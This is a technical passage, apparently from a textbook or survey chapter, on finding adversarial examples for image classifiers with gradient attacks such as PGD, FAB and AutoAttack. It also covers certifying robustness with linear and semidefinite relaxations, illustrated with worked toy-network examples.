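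DeepFool can miss the minimum even on a simple curved boundary. Suppose the label changes outside the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² = 1 and the input is (1, 0.5). At the input, the score f = x₁²/4 + x₂² − 1 is −0.5 and its gradient is (0.5, 1). The first step leads to (1.2, 0.9), which is already outside the ellipse, so DeepFool stops there, at distance 0.447 from the input, although the nearest boundary point is at distance 0.350.

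DeepFool only tries to reach the boundary, and nothing pulls it back towards the original input. Croce and Hein add such a pull in FAB, their shortest-change attack. Let x₀ be the original input, and let P(z) be the point closest to z that lies both on the current tangent plane and inside the box. Each step of FAB is

x_new = (1 − α)·P(x) + α·P(x₀).

The weight α is d / (d + d₀), where d and d₀ are the distances from x and x₀ to the plane. The attack caps α at a small value such as 0.1 because the tangent plane describes the boundary well only near x. FAB also steps slightly past the plane to cross the boundary sooner. Whenever the label has flipped, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to x₀ and continues from there, so it follows the boundary towards points closer to x₀.

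In the ellipse example, FAB's first point is also (1.2, 0.9) if we leave out the small extra step. FAB then moves back to (1.18, 0.86) and takes a new tangent plane. The next point is at distance 0.354, about 1% above the minimum.

Following the boundary helps only if the attack has reached the right part of it. In the one-input network with the score −x + 6·max(0, x − 1), the gradient at x = 0 points left. DeepFool moves to x = −2 in one step and stops, although the class also changes at x = 1.6, which is closer.

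### Climbing the loss inside a ball

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works at a fixed radius ε. In ℓ∞ distance, each step is

x_new = Π(x + η·sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the loss that the attack tries to raise, η is the step size, and Π moves every pixel back into its allowed range, within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. The attack usually starts at a random point in the ball. Despite its name, it ascends the loss. A single step of size ε from the original image is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method.

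For a two-class linear classifier, that single step is already optimal. For a network, PGD relies on the slope leading to a loss high enough to flip the label. It can cross the boundary anywhere, and it isn't designed to make the change smaller.

The step size strongly affects the result. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces APGD, which sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points that get closer together later in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far. It also adds momentum, so each move continues part of the previous one.

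### A cycle of four vertices

In the graph network, such a search fails at the centre of the box, where every pair of values is equal and every ReLU receives 0. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, which makes every gradient zero. Any other fixed slope gives the same result, because the two ReLUs of each edge contribute gradients of opposite sign that cancel. PGD therefore never moves from the centre, and DeepFool divides by zero.

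A random start avoids this problem but not the next one. The following calculation does not come from a published paper. Take a graph of four vertices joined in a ring, so that

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₁|.

The maximum cut is 4, because the vertices can alternate between the two groups. The largest sum within ℓ∞ distance ε of the centre is therefore 8ε. Now run sign-gradient ascent from a uniformly random point of the cube:

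1. The four starting values are all different, with probability 1. The slope of g in a vertex's value is 2 if that value is higher than both its neighbours, −2 if it is lower than both, and 0 if it lies between them.
2. The values can be in 24 orders. In eight of them, two opposite vertices are both higher than the other two. All four values then move outwards, and the run ends at a best corner, where g is 8ε.
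3. In the other 16 orders, one vertex is above both neighbours, one is below both, and the remaining two lie between their neighbours. Only the highest and lowest values move. The sum is always twice the difference between them, so the run ends at 4ε.

The search finds the best value with probability 1/3 and otherwise stops at half that value. Using a smaller step size or more steps doesn't change this, because the two middle values have a slope of exactly 0 throughout. Momentum doesn't help either, because those values have never moved.

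The bad stopping points lie on a plateau, where each middle value can move a little in either direction without changing the sum. If both moved far enough in the right directions, the sum could then increase, but this can't be seen from the slope on the plateau. DeepFool in ℓ∞ distance has the same difficulty. From a start very close to the centre with one of the 16 bad orders, it reaches the boundary in one step at distance τ/4, twice the true distance of τ/8.

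If the graph consists of k separate rings, each ring behaves independently, so a run finds the overall maximum with probability (1/3)^k. On average, a run reaches 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of each ring's best value. For large k, nearly every run ends close to this average, so an attack that searches over the radius would return about 1.5 times the true distance.

With 100 rings, the network has 400 inputs and 800 ReLUs, and a run reaches the maximum with probability about 2 × 10^−48. About 95% of runs end between 62% and 71% of the maximum. Even the best of 100,000 runs would typically reach only about 77% of it.

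### Agreement between restarts

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a very similar experiment on real networks. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The end points, however, were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would typically be.

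Mądry and colleagues concluded that the inner problem of adversarial training, finding the worst change within the ball, is tractable for methods that use only gradients. They also conjectured that no such method would find much better maxima than PGD. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), attributes to them the stronger claim that the maxima PGD finds are similar to the global maximum, but they wrote that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values.

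Runs on the 100-ring network also end far apart with very similar values, and none of 100,000 restarts comes near the maximum. The values are similar because the search often fails on each of many independent parts, and these failures average out. A trained network may not have this structure. But restarts can give similar values whether those values are at the maximum or at two thirds of it, so the restart experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

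Croce and Hein later ran PGD with momentum at seven step sizes on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and on two others. With 1,000 steps, it tended to level off at a lower average loss than APGD reached, whatever the step size. So a loss that has stopped rising may still be below what another gradient method can find, although APGD often lowered robust accuracy only modestly more than PGD did.

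Loss curves can also mislead when one compares networks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures how the loss rises over 20 steps of PGD in two adversarially trained networks. At a radius of 0.1, the curves are almost the same and end 0.052 apart, but the networks' robust accuracies at a radius of 0.2 differ substantially. This may be partly because the curves were measured at half that radius.

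### Why the search often succeeds

An attack at a fixed radius doesn't need the maximum of the loss. Any point that flips the label will do, and if the radius is well above the minimum adversarial distance, many points may. In the 100-ring network, a run succeeds when its share of the best value is at least the minimum distance divided by the radius. Counting the rings that have to succeed gives the following rates for a single random start:

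| Radius ÷ minimum distance | Share of runs that find an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | less than one in a billion |
| 1.4 | about 3% |
| 1.5 | about 48% |
| 1.6 | about 97% |
| 2 | all |

The same attack is thus nearly useless for measuring the exact minimum distance, but it always finds an adversarial example within twice that distance. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be accurate even when the measured distances are not. An image whose nearest adversarial example is far inside the radius ε counts as an error even if the attack finds only a much more distant one, provided that one is also within ε. Only images with a minimum distance slightly below ε are likely to be misjudged.

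#### Networks with random weights

For some networks, there are proofs that a gradient attack succeeds. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units. The score is

f(x) = (1/√k)·(a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)),

and its sign decides the class. Each w_j is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, each a_j is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function. The input x is fixed and has length √d.

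With high probability, the score at x is at most a constant and the gradient has at least a constant length. If f were linear, it would therefore cross 0 within a constant distance along the gradient. Ignoring constants, this distance is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1/28 for 784 inputs. The proof shows that f is close enough to linear for a step of this size to work. For a smooth activation, the second derivative along any line is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d and one step of constant length flips the sign of f.

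For ReLU networks, the theorem requires a width between roughly d·log²(d) and e^(d^0.24). For these networks, the step can follow the fixed direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k, which doesn't depend on the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result for two-layer networks to more activation functions.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) prove a similar result for deeper networks with independent Gaussian weights. One gradient step is again enough to find an adversarial example, and its size relative to the input is at most a constant times 1/√d. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. The result assumes that the depth stays fixed as the network grows and that the narrowest layer is wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest. Some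 limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows like a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function and has no nearby adversarial examples.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gives an earlier theorem for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks, following the gradient continuously over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the network's output. The theorem uses this short path instead of a single gradient step.

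When f is nearly linear, a gradient step also finds a change close to the shortest in ℓ2 distance. Suppose the gradient varies by at most a fraction q of its length within the region searched. Then no change shorter than |f(x)| / ((1 + q)‖∇f(x)‖) can flip the sign of f, and a gradient step of length |f(x)| / ((1 − q)‖∇f(x)‖) is enough to flip it. For q = 0.1, the second length is 22% greater than the first.

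These theorems are compatible with Soltanalian's result that small random noise doesn't make exact verification easy, because that noise leaves a carefully designed network mostly intact, while the theorems assume that every weight is random. Neither result describes a trained network, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Adversarial training can weaken it as far as attacks are concerned, since Bubeck and colleagues point out that such training can produce networks that partly resist a single gradient step but not several.

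### Gradient masking

A search can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence removes useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to the picture then has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is 0 and PGD doesn't move. But rounding makes the flat picture (0.6, 0.4) less robust. Pictures just beyond (0.65, 0.25) now round to (0.7, 0.2) and count as contrast, which reduces the minimum ℓ2 distance from 0.212 to 0.158.

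An attacker can get around the rounding by ignoring it when computing the gradient. The original network's gradient at the rounded picture is (1, −1), and moving in that direction flips the label at (0.75, 0.25), at distance 0.212. This isn't the nearest adversarial example, but it shows that the defence doesn't work at that radius.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this idea in a general attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the defended network normally to compute its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. They distinguish three causes of masking and give a remedy for each:

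- Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. BPDA handles these.
- Some add randomness, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run a long computation through which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. The attack searches over different variables that avoid it.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed robustness, without proof, against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the radii chosen in the defences' own papers. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that showed no masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031.

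#### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing:

1. A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
2. An attack without access to the gradients does better than one that uses them.
3. An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger radius doesn't increase the success rate.

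They warn that the list may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. They study defences that add random noise to the network, and argue that the absence of the five signs is not conclusive.

The 100-ring network supports this argument, although it contains no defence. From a random start, one large step reaches the same value as many small ones. Success rises to 100% as the radius grows. Random corners of the cube reach only about half the best value, so sampling does worse than the gradient attack. At least four of the five signs are therefore missing, but the reported distance is about 1.5 times the true distance.

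#### Masking without a defence

Rounding error can mask gradients too. An untargeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy of the correct class. With two classes and a lead of m for the correct one, the slope of this loss with respect to the lead has size 1/(1 + e^m). PGD in ℓ∞ distance uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny slope is enough if the computer can represent it. When the lead exceeds about 104, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the slope to exactly 0, and the attack stops.

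Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can reduce the gradients to zero without changing any label. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its scores by a constant restored the gradients and made PGD far more effective. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the scale of the scores cancels. FAB also gives the same result at any scale, because its step to a tangent plane divides the score by its slope.

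*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that two networks that classify marks on voting ballots returned zero gradients during attacks, even though they had no added defence. The paper traces the zeros to floating-point error in networks that often assign one class a probability of exactly 1. On a third undefended network, APGD's success didn't rise steadily with the radius, which is close to the fifth warning sign. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The modification was needed because the standard loss uses the third-highest class score, and these classifiers have only two classes.

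Deliberate defences still produce masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, in the hope of removing adversarial changes. One of them, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, performs well against attacks that compute gradients through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapses when the attacker uses BPDA with a substitute network or an attack without gradients. Another compression model, trained to reconstruct more realistic images, keeps most of its accuracy under the same tests. PGD with the true gradients is usually the best attack against it or close to the best, which is evidence against masking but doesn't prove that no closer adversarial examples exist.

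### Combining attacks

Different attacks stop for different reasons, so running several and keeping the best result for each image gives a tighter upper bound than any one of them. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with APGD, combines four:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, run against nine target classes;
- FAB, also run against nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

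Plateaus that stop the first three attacks may not stop the fourth. On a ring, for example, the fourth attack can get off the plateau by randomly changing several values at once.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim that it finds the worst case. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks.

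Researchers sometimes leave out parts of the package to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB because it is much less effective on the paper's networks, and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The paper acknowledges that the shortened test will miss adversarial examples for some borderline images. Leaving out an attack can raise the measured robust accuracy but cannot lower it, so shortened tests favour the network.

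### Distance from the best known result

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they recorded the shortest distance that any attack found. An attack's score for a network depends on the area between its curve of robust accuracy against radius and the curve for these shortest distances. In terms of distances, the score equals

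(ε₀ − average distance of the attack) / (ε₀ − average shortest distance),

where ε₀ is the largest of the shortest distances, the averages cover the correctly labelled images, and any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀.

No attack scored 100% on average. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞ distance. A score of 92.9% can correspond to distances that are more than 7.1% too long. For example, if ε₀ is 1 and the average shortest distance is 0.3, an attack with that score finds an average distance of 0.35, which is 17% too long. Two implementations of DeepFool scored only 32.3% and 40.6% in ℓ2 distance, so the small changes it found in 2015 were not close to the smallest that later attacks could find.

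Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and none uses a fixed step size. Results also depend heavily on the implementation. In ℓ1 distance on CIFAR-10, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, but a version in a popular library scored about 26% because it ran five random starts instead of one at each radius and used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet in ℓ∞ distance, the original implementation scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while a version in another library scored 97% with the DLR loss.

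*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a later account of the benchmark, calls the combined curve the "best-known lower bound on robustness". The true curve may be lower. If all the attacks in the comparison stopped at two thirds of the best value on the 100-ring network, each would score close to 100%, even though the true distance would be a third shorter than they reported.

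## Convex relaxations and the lower bounds they give

A failed attack doesn't certify a radius, and most networks have too many linear pieces to check one at a time. A convex relaxation instead covers the whole ball of inputs within the radius at once. It takes the set of values the network's units can take for inputs in the ball, enlarges it to a convex set, and finds the largest margin loss over that set. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find the global maximum. If that maximum is negative for every wrong class, no input in the ball changes the label, so the radius is certified.

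If the maximum is positive, an adversarial example may or may not exist, because the enlarged set contains combinations of values that no input produces, and the maximum may be at one of them. For the same reason, a relaxation is less useful for finding adversarial examples, as Kolter and Wong (2017) point out in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*.

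### One ReLU at a time

Let a be the input of a ReLU and z its output, and suppose that a stays between l and u for all inputs in the ball. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always equals a. Both equations are linear, so there is nothing to relax. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph consists of two segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The convex hull of this bent line is the triangle with those three corners:

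z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's greatest height above the graph is −ul/(u − l), at a = 0. This height is 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1, but 0.09 for l = −0.1 and u = 1, so a ReLU that is almost always on adds little error.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the search for the largest margin loss in an ℓ∞ ball into a linear program. In the one-input network with the score −x + 6·max(0, x − 1), gradient attacks from x = 0 found an adversarial example at distance 2 and missed the one at 1.6. At radius 1.5, the ReLU's input x − 1 lies between −2.5 and 0.5, so the relaxation bounds its output by (x + 1.5)/6. The score is therefore at most −x + (x + 1.5) = 1.5, which certifies the radius because the class changes only when the score reaches 2. The same calculation certifies every radius below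 1.6, so the relaxation is exact for this example.

### Passing bounds from layer to layer

The triangle depends on l and u, which have to be computed first. This is easy in the first hidden layer, where a unit's input is a linear function w·x + b. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, that input ranges over w·x₀ + b ± ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm. For a unit in a later layer, one can solve two linear programs over the relaxed earlier layers, one for l and one for u. A network with 10,000 hidden units takes up to 20,000 linear programs per image.

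Fast-Lin, an algorithm from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoids the linear programs by replacing the triangle with the strip between two parallel lines. With s = u/(u − l), the strip is

s·a ≤ z ≤ s(a − l).

Suppose a unit in the second layer receives v₁z₁ + … + v_nz_n + c. To bound this sum from above, Fast-Lin replaces each z_k with its upper line if the weight v_k is positive and with its lower line if v_k is negative. To bound it from below, it does the opposite. Each bound is a linear function of the network's input, so the dual norm gives the largest value of the upper bound and the smallest value of the lower bound over the ball. These become u and l for the unit, and the algorithm continues with the next layer.

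Because the lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds have the same slopes and differ only in their constants. One series of matrix products therefore gives both bounds for a whole layer, with an amount of computation similar to running the network. At the last layer, Fast-Lin bounds the difference between two scores, and bisection on ε finds the largest radius it can certify.

The disadvantage is a looser lower bound. For l = −1 and u = 1, the lower line reaches −0.5 at a = −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Two later methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, keep the upper line but let the lower line have a different slope, which gives tighter bounds. In all these methods, a range that is too wide in one layer widens the ranges in every later layer.

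### The triangle graph

The graph network of a triangle shows how the error arises. The search starts at the centre of the box, the class changes when |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃| reaches 1, and the true ℓ∞ distance is ¼. Within radius ε, each difference x_i − x_j lies between −2ε and 2ε. The two ReLUs of an edge receive this difference and its negative, and their upper lines are

(x_i − x_j + 2ε)/2 and (x_j − x_i + 2ε)/2.

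These add up to 2ε. The three edges together contribute at most 6ε, so the relaxation certifies every radius below 1/6.

The true maximum is 4ε. An edge contributes 2ε only if its two values are at opposite ends of their range, which can't be true of all three pairs at once. The linear relaxation allows all three edges to reach 2ε together, even when all three inputs are ½. At radius 0.2, for example, the relaxed maximum is 1.2 and the true maximum is 0.8, so the relaxation can't certify this radius even though it is safe.

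For a graph with E edges, the relaxation certifies a radius of τ/(2E), as long as this radius fits in the box. This is the same lower bound that came from counting edges, so it is at least half the true distance. The bound is exact if all the edges can cross at once, as in the network of 100 separate rings. For that network, the linear relaxation gives the true distance, τ/800, without searching, while gradient attacks typically return about 1.5 times that distance.

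### The dual as a backward pass

Solving the linear program exactly is slow for a large network, because the program has a variable for every hidden unit. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program in which each feasible point gives a bound on the optimum of the first. Kolter and Wong observed that feasible points of this dual are easy to construct. To bound a score from above, one proceeds almost exactly as in backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients:

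1. Start with the value 1 at the score, and move backwards by multiplying by the weights of each layer.
2. At a ReLU that is always on, keep the value. At one that is always off, replace it with 0.
3. At an unstable ReLU, multiply a positive value by u/(u − l), and a negative value by any number α between 0 and 1.
4. At the input, the result is a vector ν. In ℓ∞ distance, the bound is ν·x₀, plus the contribution of the biases, plus ε‖ν‖₁, plus |l| times the value for each unstable ReLU where that value is positive.

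On the triangle graph, the value arriving at each ReLU is 1, which step 3 turns into ½. The two ReLUs of an edge then cancel at the input, so ν = 0. The same cancellation gave PGD a zero gradient at the centre, so it did not move. But the six unstable ReLUs still contribute 2ε × ½ = ε each, so the bound is 6ε, the same as before.

The number α is the slope of the lower line. With α = u/(u − l), the two lines are parallel and the method computes the same layer bounds as Fast-Lin. Other values of α can tighten the bound, and gradient descent can search for them. The problem isn't convex in α, so gradient descent may stop at a poor value, but the bound is valid for every α.

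### Semidefinite relaxations

The linear relaxation does not account for one input affecting several edges. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a relaxation of the maximum cut problem that partly accounts for this. The largest sum over the cube is at a corner, where each input i is ½ + εs_i, with s_i equal to 1 or −1. The edge between inputs i and j then contributes ε(1 − s_is_j). Goemans and Williamson replace each sign s_i with a unit vector v_i, and each product s_is_j with the dot product v_i·v_j. Finding the vectors that maximize the sum is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

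For the triangle, the best choice is three vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Each pair then has inner product −½, so each edge contributes 1.5ε and the total is 4.5ε, which certifies a radius of 2/9. Goemans and Williamson prove that the relaxed cut is at most about 1.14 times the maximum cut, so the certified radius is at least 87.8% of the true distance for every graph. For the complete graph with 20 vertices, the semidefinite bound equals the true distance, 1/200, while the linear relaxation gives 1/380.

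Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relax arbitrary ReLU networks in a similar way. The equation z = max(0, a) is equivalent to

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0.

The last condition involves products of variables. The relaxation treats each product as an entry of a matrix and requires only that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This limits how units can vary together, even units in different layers.

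For the triangle graph, this general relaxation lies between the other two. This calculation is not from a published paper. Each input's deviation from ½ becomes a vector of length at most ε, and each edge contributes the length of the difference between its two vectors. When the vectors are 120 degrees apart, this length is √3·ε. Goemans and Williamson get a smaller number by using the fact that the maximum is at a corner. Every difference there has size 0 or 2ε, so its size equals its square divided by 2ε. The table also includes interval bounds, which record only the range of each unit.

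| Relaxation | Bound per edge | Bound on the sum | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | 12ε | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| Linear | 2ε | 6ε | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Semidefinite, for any ReLU network | 1.73ε | 5.20ε | 0.192 |
| Semidefinite, Goemans–Williamson | 1.5ε | 4.5ε | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 |
| None (exact) | 1.33ε on average | 4ε | 1/4 = 0.25 |

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) analyzes the relaxation for ReLU networks on a least-squares version of the attack problem. It proves that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explains why it is usually too conservative for several layers. The triangle graph has only one hidden layer, but its problem uses ℓ∞ distance and a different objective, and the relaxation isn't exact for it.

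Raghunathan and colleagues report that their relaxation was tighter than earlier ones and gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it. The relaxation is computationally demanding because its matrix has a row and a column for every input and hidden unit. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, the matrix has about 1.65 million entries.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) measured how long semidefinite verification takes on MNIST. Running a semidefinite verifier on every image took 156 minutes and certified 22% of them. Running a linear verifier first, and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images, took 72 minutes and certified 36%. In principle, the tighter semidefinite relaxation should have certified as many images alone, but its solver often failed to converge. Faster versions exist, such as SDP-CROWN, which adds constraints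 from the semidefinite relaxation to CROWN's layer-by-layer bounds.

### How large the gap is

For very small networks, exact distances are available for comparison. The 2018 paper on Fast-Lin used digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer. The table shows average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images with random target labels.

| Layers | Fast-Lin | Full linear program | Exact (Reluplex) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
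| 2 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

The true distance was 2.5 times the Fast-Lin bound for the smaller network and 3 times for the larger one. Solving the full linear program barely improved the bound, so most of the error came from the triangles rather than the parallel lines. The distances found by the attack were much closer, at 4% and 19% above the true distance.

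On a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.022 in 1.1 seconds per image, and a linear-programming method certified 0.024 in 53 seconds. Multiplying the layers' stretch factors, as Szegedy and colleagues had proposed, gave 0.00007. The attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.148, almost seven times the Fast-Lin bound. The true distance lies between these two values, but nobody knows where.

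To measure the best result that this kind of relaxation could give, Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for the range of every hidden unit, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Robust error is 100% minus the robust accuracy at the given ℓ∞ radius. An exact solver was limited to an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time.

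| Training | Radius | Error on unaltered images | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, best linear relaxation | Upper bound, Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxed bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the relaxed bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
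| On the relaxed bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best linear relaxation failed to certify at least 27% of the test images that are robust. It improved on the fast method of Kolter and Wong by about ten percentage points, which closed only a small part of the gap.

They also compared distances on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the adversarial examples PGD found were at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Part of these gaps may be due to PGD, which gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

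Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier and prove that duality does not get around it. One can form the dual of the original non-convex problem directly, with a multiplier for every equation in the network. For ReLU networks and most other common activations, this dual has exactly the same optimum as the dual of the relaxed problem, so it gives no better bound.

### Relaxing several units together

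The barrier applies to relaxations that consider one ReLU at a time and see only its summed input. A network that computes the larger of two numbers shows what they miss. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows an output of up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The bound on the whole expression is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, while the true maximum is 1.

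In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds on some box for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. This is surprising because the function is so simple. It never decreases when an input grows, so its largest value on a box is always at the top corner. They also show that every convex or monotone piecewise linear function of one input has a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly.

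The bound improves if the relaxation uses x₁ and x₂ separately instead of only their difference. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, so the whole expression is at most 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses this idea, relaxing each ReLU as a function of all the values that feed into it. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this relaxation outperformed the strongest possible algorithm restricted by the barrier.

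This doesn't help on the triangle graph, because each edge can reach 2ε on its own. Relaxing all three edges together helps, because their joint hull limits their total contribution to 4ε. This gives the exact distance, ¼. In the complete graph with 20 vertices, applying the same limit to every triangle limits the average contribution per edge to 4ε/3. The certified radius is then about 1/253, compared with 1/380 from relaxing each ReLU separately and a true distance of 1/200.

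For a network with one hidden layer, optimising over the convex hull of the whole layer gives the exact answer, because the scores are linear in the layer's outputs. But for graph networks, an efficient way to do this would also compute the maximum cut.

With two hidden layers, even perfect hulls are not enough. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

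u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). The hull of all the possible values of u therefore contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. But no input produces u = (1, 1), and the smallest output that any input gives is 1. If the label changes when the output falls below ½, no input in the box is adversarial, but a relaxation that works layer by layer can never prove it. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

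A relaxation that treats several consecutive layers jointly would solve this example, but Mao and colleagues show that the problem returns in deeper networks. They insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation can no longer cover both halves at once. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, there is a network for which every relaxation that treats only that fraction jointly is inexact. A similar result holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. Only the hull of the entire network is always exact, and finding it is no easier than the original problem.

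These theorems are separate from the NP-hardness results, which limit what a relaxation can guarantee in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues, for instance, prove that approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any factor is NP-hard. The relaxations of Mao and colleagues fail on some networks even with unlimited computing time on each group of layers. Neither kind of result determines how large the error is on a trained network.

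Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. Their construction appends layers that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing the range that the relaxation is meant to find. A more practical way to tighten the bounds is to split the input set into parts and relax the network separately on each part. Most modern exact solvers are based on this method.

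### Training a network to be easy to relax

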